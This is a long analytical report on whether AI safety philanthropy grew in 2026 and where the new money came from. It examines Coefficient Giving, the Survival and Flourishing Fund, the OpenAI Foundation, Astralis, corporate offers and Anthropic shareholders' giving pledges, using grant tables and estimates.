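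EA Funds has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Its database showed $0.3 million in 2026 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, then $0.69 million two weeks later, because EA Funds had added seven grants from the first quarter. A separate chart of the fund's payouts shows $1.52 million for 2026, although the chart and the database agree to the dollar for 2025. Records of a finished year tend to be much more complete than records of the current one, so comparing the two understates growth.

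The records fit Coefficient's plan to commit $1 billion in 2026, but they confirm only a little over half of it. The rest depends on Coefficient's own statements. The August figure is particularly hard to check. The grants to Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman come to about $148 million, so even if Coefficient approved all three in August, about $200 million of that month's figure is unaccounted for. Some of this may be among the 75 grants on the main list, and some may be the Resolution grant, if Coefficient announced it earlier but counted it in August.

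The lists are incomplete, but they show larger grants in 2026. The average on the main list is $3.2 million, nearly twice the 2025 average, even though three very large grants are missing. Coefficient may publish small grants later than large ones, which would exaggerate the difference. It has also started to hand the work of making small grants to other organisations. In September it gave BlueDot Impact its career-transition programme, along with a grant to pay for it. One large grant to BlueDot will now replace many small ones on Coefficient's list, and the small ones will appear on BlueDot's.

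### Grants that cover several years

Epoch AI's renewal shows how a multi-year grant can raise one year's total of commitments by much more than it raises the recipient's annual funding. According to Coefficient Giving, the $68 million grant over three years is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four. The earlier support was therefore under $34 million, or $8.5 million a year, compared with about $22.7 million a year now. That is an increase to at least about 2.7 times the old level, which matches Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. But the 2026 entry is the full $68 million, at least eight times the old annual average, and the list will have no entry for Epoch in 2027 or 2028 unless Coefficient makes another grant.

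The timing of payments matters more for Redwood. The new grant and the $36 million from November 2025 bring Coefficient's promises to Redwood to $106 million in under a year. Coefficient has not published a payment schedule, but if it pays the new grant in equal monthly amounts from September, only about $12 million of it will reach Redwood in 2026.

This distorts the growth rate only if the average grant length changes. Coefficient made multi-year grants in 2025 as well, including the three-year grant to BlueDot. If the average length stayed the same, annual support would eventually grow as fast as commitments. In an extreme case, where the average grant covered one year in 2025 and two years in 2026, Coefficient's commitments would still rise from $351 million to $1 billion, but the support they provide per year would rise only from $351 million to $500 million, or by about 40 per cent.

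Nobody publishes the average length of Coefficient's grants. The real increase is probably between 40 per cent and the near-tripling in commitments, because Coefficient now wants its strongest grantees to plan for expansion, and it is hard to hire people on a one-year budget.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides a much cleaner test, because it publishes the donor's name beside each recommendation. Its recommendations grew by 84 per cent, from $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025 to $63.13 million across 115 grants in the main round of 2026. The individual entries on its website add up to the announced split for 2026, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's part was about $200,000 less than in 2025, so the entire increase came from Moskovitz, another established donor.

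The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that most of the $34.33 million recommended in that round had not been paid when the round was announced. Grantees had already received $6.15 million, less than a fifth of the total, through the fund's faster grants. Another $18.47 million was waiting for distribution. The remaining $9.71 million, more than a quarter of the total, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money from someone else.

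The 2026 list includes about $9.0 million in matching pledges, again all from Tallinn. Excluding matching pledges, his giving through the main round was $25.1 million in 2026 and $24.6 million in 2025, so it was flat with or without them. All of Moskovitz's money is unconditional.

These pledges could bring in new donors. METR was to get $775,000 outright and up to $1.43 million more if it could raise outside money. The fund also favours applicants who accept part of their money as a pledge, because its ranking takes account of the outside donations a pledge would attract. A grantee that claims its full pledge has raised outside money, but the fund's list doesn't identify the donors, who may be existing supporters giving a little more.

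The fund announced $64.58 million in grants for 2026 on 30 September, but two weeks later it had cut this total by about $1.4 million, partly because it withdrew a grant from a researcher over his public statements. He could keep an earlier payment he had already received. Some other applications never reached the list. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind the fund's process, acknowledged that it had not processed some of the grants that evaluators recommended.

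As in 2025, some of the grants are for causes clearly separate from AI safety, such as biosecurity, longevity and food supplies after disasters. These come to at least $4.8 million in 2026. Without them, AI would still get up to twice the roughly $29 million that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted for 2025.

Moskovitz's largest contribution, $3.0 million, was for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. This was one of the funding gaps left by Good Ventures that Todd hoped new donors would fill, but Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, filled at least part of it himself. He seems to have been willing to fund, through a different group of evaluators, work that his own foundation had given up. He contributed to 70 of the 115 grants, and Tallinn contributed to all of them.

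Moskovitz's arrival also explains most of the gap between the Survival and Flourishing Fund's forecast and the result. In the spring, the fund named Tallinn as the round's only donor, so its forecast presumably left out Moskovitz's money. Tallinn alone gave $6 million more than the upper end of that forecast.

### Who paid for the fund's earlier rounds

Manifund describes the 2026 round as the first that the fund ran for more than one donor, but this is wrong. The announcement of the late 2023 round by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) names two, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The fund's full grant list goes back to 2019 and shows several others:

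| Donor besides Tallinn | When | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | Four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | $0.99 million |
| Casey and Family Foundation | Late 2021 | $0.50 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Late 2023 and 2024 | $2.55 million |
| Blake Borgeson | 2024 | $0.40 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 2026 | $29.03 million |

Borgeson's money and $1 million of the institute's went to a special round on computer chips with built-in controls on their use. The four donors before Moskovitz gave about $4.4 million in five years, out of roughly $150 million that the fund had organised by the end of 2025. Moskovitz gave more than six times as much in a single round. Even the fund's starting money, a grant of about $2 million in 2019, came from a charity that Tallinn had financed.

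McCaleb's name is surprising because his Navigation Fund was the only newcomer Todd mentioned in 2024. McCaleb had already been giving about $250,000 a round since 2020, to groups including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. It's debatable whether that makes him an established donor, since $1 million over two years is little compared with the $20 million a year his foundation later announced. But he clearly began supporting the field before ChatGPT was released, so a new foundation doesn't always mean a new donor.

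### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, the funding platform that Lightcone Infrastructure launched in July, is harder to trace. It originally expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, but by 1 November it expected to distribute $45 million. By mid-November it had settled the grants and published a report on the round.

The amounts in the launch post add up to about $24 million. Besides the money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, this total includes about $2 million from that fund's spin-off, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and about $300,000 from Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller. The other $20 million or so of the expected $45 million has no public source.

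On 1 November the website still named the same funders but no longer mentioned the anonymous donors, and it gave amounts only for the two funds. Moskovitz had been prepared to give $10 million over the first year if things went well, so he may have given some of that early. Tallinn may also have given more than planned, but an unnamed donor could equally have supplied much of the difference. Funders can join or leave the platform at any time and commit nothing in advance, so the list at launch did not reliably show who would give.

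When several funders want to support the same project, the platform divides the cost among them in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one donor gives $20 million in a round and another gives $1 million, and both want to fund a $210,000 project, the first pays $200,000 and the second $10,000. The grant then has two donors, although the first might have been willing to pay for all of it. Counting the names beside each grant would make small donors look far more important than they are, so only the amounts are informative.

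Not all of this money will count as AI safety donations either. Manifold Markets, a prediction market that is to receive $275,000, was one of the first grantees to announce its award. The grant platform also accepts applications first submitted to Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund. The same project can therefore appear in several databases, and anyone adding them together has to check for double counting.

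### What grantees report about their funders

Funding can appear in grantees' announcements before funders list it. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) described commitments that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had obtained during 2025. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year, so funding counted towards 2025 paid for some of the field's expansion in 2026.

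FAR.AI named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as its five main supporters, but did not say how much each had promised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, including a $719,000 matching pledge, which is about 3 per cent of the $30 million total. Schmidt Sciences divided its $10 million for that year among 27 projects. The AI Safety Fund had only a little over $10 million for all its grantees since 2023. Coefficient therefore probably provided most of the $30 million, unless the Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave an unusually large amount.

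The five supporters also overlap. The AI Safety Fund gets its money from four AI companies and several philanthropic partners. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, those partners include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, so both support FAR.AI by two routes. FAR.AI called its supporters a diverse group and argued that this protects its independence. That may be true of funding decisions, because the five organisations choose their grantees separately, but their money comes from fewer independent fortunes than the list suggests.

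Besides its $68 million from Coefficient, Epoch was to receive $646,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, $542,000 of it from Moskovitz. Most of the money from both funders comes from his household.

More of BlueDot's funding could have come from new donors. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. Coefficient's 2025 grant accounts for $25.6 million of that, leaving about $45 million. This remainder must include Coefficient's payment for the career-transition programme, the size of which is not public. BlueDot has not said where the rest came from.

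### How much growth the records show, and whose money it is

A conservative total is possible using only published grants and the three large ones missing from Coefficient's lists. In millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, by early November |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, public lists | 409.3 | 286.9 |
| Coefficient, three unlisted grants | – | 240.0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34.3 | 63.1 |
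| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | no figure |
| BlueDot Impact | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Manifund | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the rows | 460.7 | 606.9 |

On these figures, giving had already risen by about 32 per cent with nearly two months of the year left. This is probably far too low, since it counts just over half of what Coefficient says it will commit and omits Lightcone Commons. The multi-year grants to Redwood and others bias the figure upward. Still, the total doesn't rely on forecasts or job adverts, and it is enough to show that commitments rose. Manifund's forecasts imply that they more than tripled, but that depends on money that is not yet in any public list.

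Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for nearly all of the visible increase. The Fund's part of it is attributed to Moskovitz by name. Coefficient's lists don't identify donors, but Smith reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had provided most of the $7 billion it has given away since it began. Other donors may have paid for part of some grants. Even so, nearly all the growth traceable to specific grants appears to come from one couple who have funded the field for a decade.

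That result partly reflects which funders publish their grants. Astralis had raised more than $60 million for 2026 by August, but its website gives no totals, and most of the money that Longview moves is just as hard to trace. Manifund estimates in its database that JueYan Zhang's fund has given $47 million since it started, but can itemise only 9 per cent of it. A rich person who became worried about AI last year would quite likely start with an adviser or a pooled fund like these, so even a large donation might not appear in any public grant list.

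## Evidence from individual cases: funders that were new to AI safety

Some new funders can be found through their own announcements as well as through grant lists. For each one, it helps to know when it began giving, whose money it uses, what drew it to AI safety, and how much of the money it promised has been paid. One clear case proves that new donors exist, but even a long list wouldn't show how common they are, because donors who want privacy don't issue press releases as those seeking publicity or partners do.

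### The OpenAI Foundation's money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it restructured its business as a for-profit company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26 per cent. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times.

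The Foundation had little experience of giving money away. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026) put its grants for 2024 at $7.6 million. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, nearly all of it through one programme for community groups. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) listed job training for young people and mental health support for veterans among that programme's purposes. Subtracting the programme's $40.5 million leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, so Manifund's figure of zero for AI safety in 2025 must be roughly right.

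The OpenAI Foundation's largest pledge is $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, the Foundation's term for its work on the risks that come with more capable AI. The only timeframe given is "in the years ahead". In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), board chair Bret Taylor set a goal of at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of that would count towards the $25 billion. At that pace, fulfilling the larger pledge would take more than 25 years.

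A billion dollars is also only 0.6 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent a year, which here would be over $8 billion, but it isn't legally a private foundation. Nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so how much it can spend depends on the company's value and on opportunities to sell.

The OpenAI Foundation has approved grants quickly since March. Manifund cites a 29 September report in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million. On 4 December, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report about the tax filing, put approvals over the previous eight months at $1 billion and disbursements at several hundred million. The Foundation seems to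 have met its one-year goal more than three months early. But the goal is based on approved agreements, and grantees had received only about a quarter of the approved money by late September.

A good deal of the billion has nothing to do with AI safety. The amounts the Foundation has announced include the following:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI resilience, grants near completion in June | over $130 million |
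| Public datasets for health research | over $125 million |
| First life sciences grants, starting with Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| Community groups, arts organisations and local journalism | $50 million |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million |

The datasets cover subjects from the behaviour of small molecules to the spread of disease (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The community money goes to 163 nonprofits, which are free to use any AI product or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The Rockefeller Foundation may be paying part of the $50 million, since it announced the money as a partnership.

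Only the AI resilience grants could reasonably count as AI safety donations. The other four rows total roughly $325 million, leaving about $675 million of the approved $1 billion for AI resilience, the jobs programme and anything else.

### How much of AI resilience is AI safety

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to run the AI resilience programme. In June 2026 he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in grants, "to be shared publicly soon". The Foundation had not published a list by 1 November.

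Zaremba named four areas of work. AI model safety, which clearly counts as AI safety, covers independent testing of models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment). Zaremba described the aim as keeping humanity in control of the models it creates. Research on how AI affects young people's learning and relationships mostly falls outside the definition.

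Biosecurity and cybersecurity are harder to classify. A pandemic that a criminal engineered with the help of an AI model would be a serious harm from advanced AI, so work to prevent it could reasonably count. But Taylor's note says that the biosecurity work also covers natural outbreaks, and better air filters or protective equipment would be useful even without AI. The cybersecurity work is meant to help organisations that can't afford strong defences, and it would protect them against attackers whether or not they use AI.

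One recipient, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has disclosed that it will receive $17.2 million for a system that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Existing systems typically check for known threats, so they could miss a pathogen engineered not to match any of them. SecureBio's system sequences everything in a sample, but takes 14 days to produce a result. The grant should cut this to three days and pay for nasal swabs in three more cities.

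SecureBio also tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, which almost anyone would call AI safety work, but the grant can't pay for those tests. SecureBio says that its evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the Foundation accepted that the grant would have no influence on what SecureBio says about OpenAI's models. The restriction protects the evaluators' independence, but it also means that the money went to SecureBio's other work, which is less clearly AI safety.

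The same difficulty could affect much of the model safety programme. The Foundation wants to support independent institutions that test AI models, and OpenAI's models are among the most important to test. An evaluator may hesitate to take money from a body that controls one of the companies it assesses. This could be one reason the list is late, though a small staff is at least as likely an explanation. Manifund found three publicly named people in AI resilience, one of whom runs the biosecurity work, and the Foundation was still advertising for a model safety programme officer in the autumn. The Foundation has no application process for AI safety projects.

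Manifund estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but the Foundation has never published such a figure. The note beside the estimate cites the $130 million and the $1 billion goal but doesn't explain how either leads to $250 million. The compiler may have divided the goal by four, since Taylor spread it over four areas, or may have expected grants in the second half of the year to roughly match those in the first.

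Approvals of $1 billion by December make the $250 million estimate more plausible as a figure for AI resilience commitments, but it still isn't a good figure for AI safety, because model safety is only one of the programme's four areas. If the four areas got equal amounts, model safety would receive about $62 million of the $250 million, or $32 million of the $130 million known in June. Nobody outside the Foundation knows the actual division. Using $62 million would lower Manifund's total for the whole field by about a tenth, and the forecast would still show a large rise. The change would have a bigger effect on an estimate of how much came from new sources, because the Foundation is the largest of them.

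A count that includes all of the new funder's biosecurity money should also include other funders'. Including the new funder's money for SecureBio's wastewater system but not Coefficient's $150 million for biosecurity would make the new funder look larger relative to Coefficient.

OpenAI the company also makes grants, which are easy to mistake for the Foundation's. OpenAI announced its contribution to the British government's alignment fund alongside a description of the company's own safety research, so the company probably paid. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported other company grants to 14 of more than 400 applicants. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which would use the money to set up an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. These company grants don't count as AI safety donations, even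 though the Foundation, the company's largest charitable shareholder, works on the same problems.

### Whether the Foundation is a new donor

For researchers seeking grants, the OpenAI Foundation is a new funder. It gave almost nothing to AI safety before 2026, and its money doesn't come from Moskovitz, Tallinn or anyone else who was already funding the field. A group that Coefficient turns down can now apply to the Foundation instead, at least in principle.

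However, OpenAI's nonprofit already believed that AI could be dangerous before its funds grew in 2025. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, before Longview or the Survival and Flourishing Fund existed, with the aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Zaremba writes that the early team thought success "depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem", but he now thinks alignment is only one part of what society needs. If anything, the organisation's view of the problem has broadened since then and become less focused on what most AI safety donors have in mind.

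The OpenAI nonprofit's $130 million belongs in the count because it reaches outside groups that would not otherwise have had it, but it is debatable whether this is a donation. Moskovitz could have kept his fortune or spent it on something else. The nonprofit, however, already controlled OpenAI, and the restructuring replaced its less definite claim on the company's future with shares and rights, so the public was arguably owed this money all along.

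A more practical objection is that the Foundation may not be independent of OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that other nonprofits and foundations were worried about its close ties to the company. If the company's interests decide which projects get money, the grants resemble company spending. Several of the Foundation's senior staff came from OpenAI, including Zaremba and Anna Makanju, a former vice-president there who now runs the Foundation's civil society programme. However, SecureBio's grant places no limits on what it can publish, a condition that a company wanting favourable evaluations would have had good reason to refuse.

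The Foundation has also hired from older funders. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences work, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient. According to Fortune (2026), Coefficient is a major funder of the effective altruism movement, which has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over how to develop AI. Michael Belinsky came from Schmidt Sciences. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. He is probably the board member who would most reassure established AI safety donors. Coefficient had supported SecureBio before the Foundation funded it. So the new money may go to many of the same grantees, partly because people who already know the field are helping to give it away.

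On balance, the Foundation should count as a new source of money, under AI-company wealth, rather than as a newly converted donor. ChatGPT's success led to the donation by making OpenAI's shares very valuable, not by persuading anyone. The July bulletin reasonably treated the Foundation as an exception to its remark about old funders.

### Astralis and its undisclosed donors

The Astralis Foundation is a better place to look for donors new to AI safety, mainly because it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and political parties active in AI policy. A rise in its income therefore can't come from Anthropic engineers selling shares. It might still come from outside investors in AI companies, whom the rule doesn't seem to cover.

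Astralis is a British nonprofit with a sister foundation in Sweden. It supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, including cooperation with China, and is considering work on the oversight of AI companies. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the European Union team at the Institute for Law & AI, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. All of this clearly fits the definition of AI safety. Astralis is also the kind of visibly European funder that Coefficient recommended for European policy groups.

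Most public information about Astralis's finances comes from one job advert. In August 2026 Astralis wrote that it had raised and deployed more than $30 million for more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months. The $60 million and $100 million figures for 2026 also come from the advert, and both are for money "mobilized". If the first 18 months ended in December 2025, Astralis began work in mid-2024. If its early grants were spread evenly, they would come to about $20 million for 2025, a year for which Manifund gives no figure. Its giving would then have grown about fivefold in 2026.

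Manifund's 2026 figure for Astralis may be too high, because "mobilized" could mean raised, promised or granted. In the same advert, Astralis said it aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027. If it expects to raise $100 million one year and grant $100 million the next, some of the money Manifund counts for 2026 may not reach grantees until 2027.

The main unknown is who the donors are. Astralis says that none of them dominates, and there are more than a dozen, so the average donor would be giving less than about $8 million of the planned $100 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn could be among them but can't be supplying most of the money. Astralis therefore differs from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, where one established donor accounted for all the growth.

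Astralis's growth could still have come from a dozen smaller established donors. Some rich Europeans were interested in AI risk long before ChatGPT, and a pooled fund with professional staff might have persuaded them to give more, or to move money they used to give directly. Their money would make Astralis grow without bringing new donors to AI safety. Neither Manifund nor the advert, as Manifund quotes it, identifies the donors or gives the dates of their first gifts.

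Still, if even half of the $100 million came from people who began giving after 2022, Astralis would be stronger evidence of conversion than any other case here. The July bulletin concluded that converts had brought little money, but it left out Astralis, the funder most likely to have them.

### Jan Beckers

Astralis quotes Jan Beckers on its homepage, so he may be one of its donors. If he is, some of his money could appear under both Astralis and his own GTR AI Safety Fund.

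Beckers, who founded the investment firm BIT Capital, is the clearest case of a named individual who began giving after ChatGPT's release. Besides Apollo Research, his foundation has supported the KIRA Center, Safe AI Germany and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. In September 2026 it opened the new fund to applicants anywhere in the world and at any career stage. The fund covers loss of control over AI, dangerous weapons, concentration of power, international agreements, and AI's slower effects on how people develop and behave.

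The €50 million commitment is about €17 million a year if he spends it over three years, or €7 million a year over seven. Manifund's estimate of $10 million for 2026 falls within that range, but the fund opened on 14 September, and making a full year's grants in three and a half months would be fast for a four-person organisation. The foundation has not published what it gave between 2023 and the launch, so it's impossible to tell how much of the €50 million is an increase.

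We can't tell why Beckers became interested from the date of his first grants. He is a technology investor, so the AI boom may have increased the fortune he is giving away. But he is clearly not an established donor on the public record, and he has at least put his name to a specific sum.

His foundation had a reason to publicise it. At the launch, his sister Lisa, the foundation's managing director, said that the field needed "more independent capital" and invited other funders to join. A donor with the same history who didn't want partners might have gone unnoticed.

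### Offers from companies

NVIDIA has offered British researchers computing power nominally worth $250 million. That equals Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is spread over five years, so it comes to only about $50 million a year. The offer wouldn't count as a donation even if it were cash, because it comes from a company, and it is worth less to the field than $250 million in cash.

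A research group can't pay salaries or rent with computing power. A group that needs $500,000 worth for its experiments gains little more from $5 million worth, unless it can hire people to run more experiments. The stated value also depends on NVIDIA's own prices. NVIDIA sells its chips for more than they cost to make, so the donation costs it less than the stated value. Researchers given the choice might have bought something cheaper or spent the money on staff.

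Computing power can still save donors money. A British group that gets it from NVIDIA can ask Coefficient for a smaller grant or spend the money it saves on staff. Donations might therefore be lower even though the researchers are better off. Most of the field isn't eligible for the offer.

Mercor, which supplies human experts to companies that train AI models, announced a $5 million safety research fund in September 2026. Some of this is also in kind, since awards can cover the time of experts from Mercor's own platform as well as researchers' hours, conference costs and fees for using AI models. Researchers must be in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the money goes to their institutions. Start-ups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which excludes Mercor's competitors.

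The topics are well within AI safety and include models that escape from the restricted environments where developers test them, and models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested. But even if NVIDIA's figure were cash and Mercor spent its whole fund in one year, together they would add only about 3 per cent to Manifund's total for 2026. These contributions suggest that AI safety has become respectable enough for companies to attach their names to it, but they are weak evidence of what rich individuals will do with their own money.

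### Humanity AI

Some people would say that the search for new donors has overlooked the most obvious one, Humanity AI. It is a coalition of large American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Packard, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years to give the public, and not only technology companies, a say in how AI develops. It works on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

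The argument for counting this joint commitment is quite good. Several of the foundations owe their wealth to older industries such as cars, banking and insurance, so a boom in AI shares doesn't explain their interest. They made the commitment three years after ChatGPT's release, when AI had become a major public issue. An average of $100 million a year would equal everything Astralis hopes to mobilise in 2026. A supporter might say that anyone who defines AI safety to exclude the commitment will naturally find that only the usual donors care about AI safety. People who fear that AI will undermine elections or put millions out of work also consider these serious harms.

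Rules that make AI developers accountable for what their systems do could reduce both the social harms that concern Humanity AI and the catastrophic harms that concern Coefficient. Of Humanity AI's five areas, security is the closest to AI safety. If the five areas got equal amounts and only security counted as AI safety, the coalition would add about $20 million a year, more than Beckers is likely to give.

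Counting all $500 million would require a much broader definition of AI safety, applied to every funder. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on jobs and many existing grants for education, journalism and digital rights would then count. Total donations for 2025 would also be higher, and the growth rate might be lower. Mozilla and Omidyar Network were already working on technology's effects on society before ChatGPT, so they aren't obviously new by that definition. Some of the $500 million may be grants that members would have made anyway and now describe as part of a joint programme.

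Manifund's guide to AI safety funding doesn't list Humanity AI in its table. That seems right, since a researcher who studies whether models deceive their users would probably have little chance of getting a grant there. But Humanity AI weakens any general claim that AI's prominence has failed to prompt philanthropists to give. AI's prominence seems to have prompted quite a few, though most of their money has gone to concerns other than those of AI safety donors.

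### A pledge that seems not to have arrived

Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund seems not to have delivered the $20 million a year it announced. That is more than Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025, and more than Beckers's fund can spend in a year if it keeps to its schedule. A tally of new donors based on announcements would therefore have misleadingly put McCaleb near the top.

The evidence that the money never came is weaker than it seems, because the Navigation Fund may have made grants that it hasn't published. McCaleb also founded Astera, a science institute that mainly backs Simplex, a group that studies how AI models represent the world. Some of the money he intended for AI safety may have gone to Astera. It is also unclear why the pledge disappeared from the fund's website. A change of priorities would be some evidence of how likely new donors are to keep funding AI safety, but a fall in cryptocurrency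 prices would not.

McCaleb had been giving to AI safety since 2020, so he was a weak example of a new funder even before his pledge lapsed. We can't tell from his case alone whether people without his history are more likely to lose interest, or more enthusiastic because the subject is new to them. Beckers's €50 million and Mercor's $5 million date from September 2026, and NVIDIA's offer dates from October. All three are now at the stage McCaleb's pledge was at when people were counting on it.

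## Evidence from wealth estimates: what Anthropic's shareholders may give, and when

Anthropic's shareholders have promised to give away far more than any of the new funders has. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity was worth $112 billion, about 60 times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026. Much of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, and very little of it could have reached charities in 2026, but Coefficient and EA Funds were already preparing for it.

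### How shares become grants

When an employee pledges shares to charity, Anthropic adds shares of its own, which is called the equity match. The shares can then go into a donor-advised fund. James Pollard of the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, such as Daffy. Before a company lists on the stock market, there are few chances to sell its shares, so an account full of them can't pay for much. Even after the listing, a lock-up stops many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares for some months. Once the account can sell its shares, it pays out the grants that the donor recommends.

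The match is 3-to-1 for longer-serving Anthropic employees and 1-to-1 for newer ones, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Canelakes took the terms from plan documents filed with the listing prospectus.

Suppose an early employee donates shares worth $1 million. Anthropic adds $3 million, so charity gets shares worth $4 million. A later hire who donates the same amount gets a match of $1 million, for a total of $2 million. If the share price falls by a quarter before the accounts can sell, the two gifts would be worth $3 million and $1.5 million.

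Even at the original price, AI safety groups would receive much less than these totals. If both donors gave a fifth of the money to AI safety and spread their grants over five years, the groups would receive $160,000 a year from the early employee and $80,000 a year from the later hire.

The match reportedly has limits too. In 2022 Anthropic offered new staff the 3-to-1 match on up to half of their equity, and people hired since 2025 are thought to get the 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. If so, an early employee with $1 million in shares could donate half and $2 million would go to charity, including the match, while a later hire with the same shares could donate a quarter and $500,000 would go to charity.

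Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares, which have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, they otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary Class A shares and generally turn into Class A shares when an unrelated buyer gets them. A charity selling them therefore shouldn't lose money because they lack votes.

The match also appears in Anthropic's accounts. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that, before the listing, Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. An expense like this reflects the value of shares and can be very large in a year when working charities receive almost nothing, so it shouldn't be added to a list of grants.

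### What the shareholders have promised

The co-founders have made the largest pledge, but it is also the least binding. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the prospectus, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, or directly to charities.

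The founders do not need to keep their shares to stay in control of Anthropic. A special share gives them as a group 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a founder can keep a say in how the group votes even after giving away 98 per cent of their stake.

We cannot tell from this how much they would give to AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, but his reason was economic. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The US Treasury secretary has also said that at least one co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Because Anthropic has its own safety researchers, the co-founders may well think their private money is more useful elsewhere.

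Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part in the matching programme. But an employee can take part by giving a small amount, and the money may go to a malaria charity rather than AI safety. The Associated Press found that groups working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare were preparing for the same donors.

Anthropic made a separate promise in October 2026, when it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the fund, which is 5 per cent of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Its board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund has no timetable for giving the money away.

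The fund also seems unlikely to give much to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic expects to keep doing its AI safety research inside the company and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. The only use Anthropic has suggested so far is helping with AI's effects on jobs, perhaps through direct payments to people. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so any AI safety grants it made would be closer to company spending than to donations.

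The company's other gifts follow a similar pattern. It has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and the firefighters' toy programme. Another $150 million will place early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. Anthropic has also given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes this as policy spending, not charity.

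### Two forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, who runs the public goods team at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 per cent of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually to all causes. She thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

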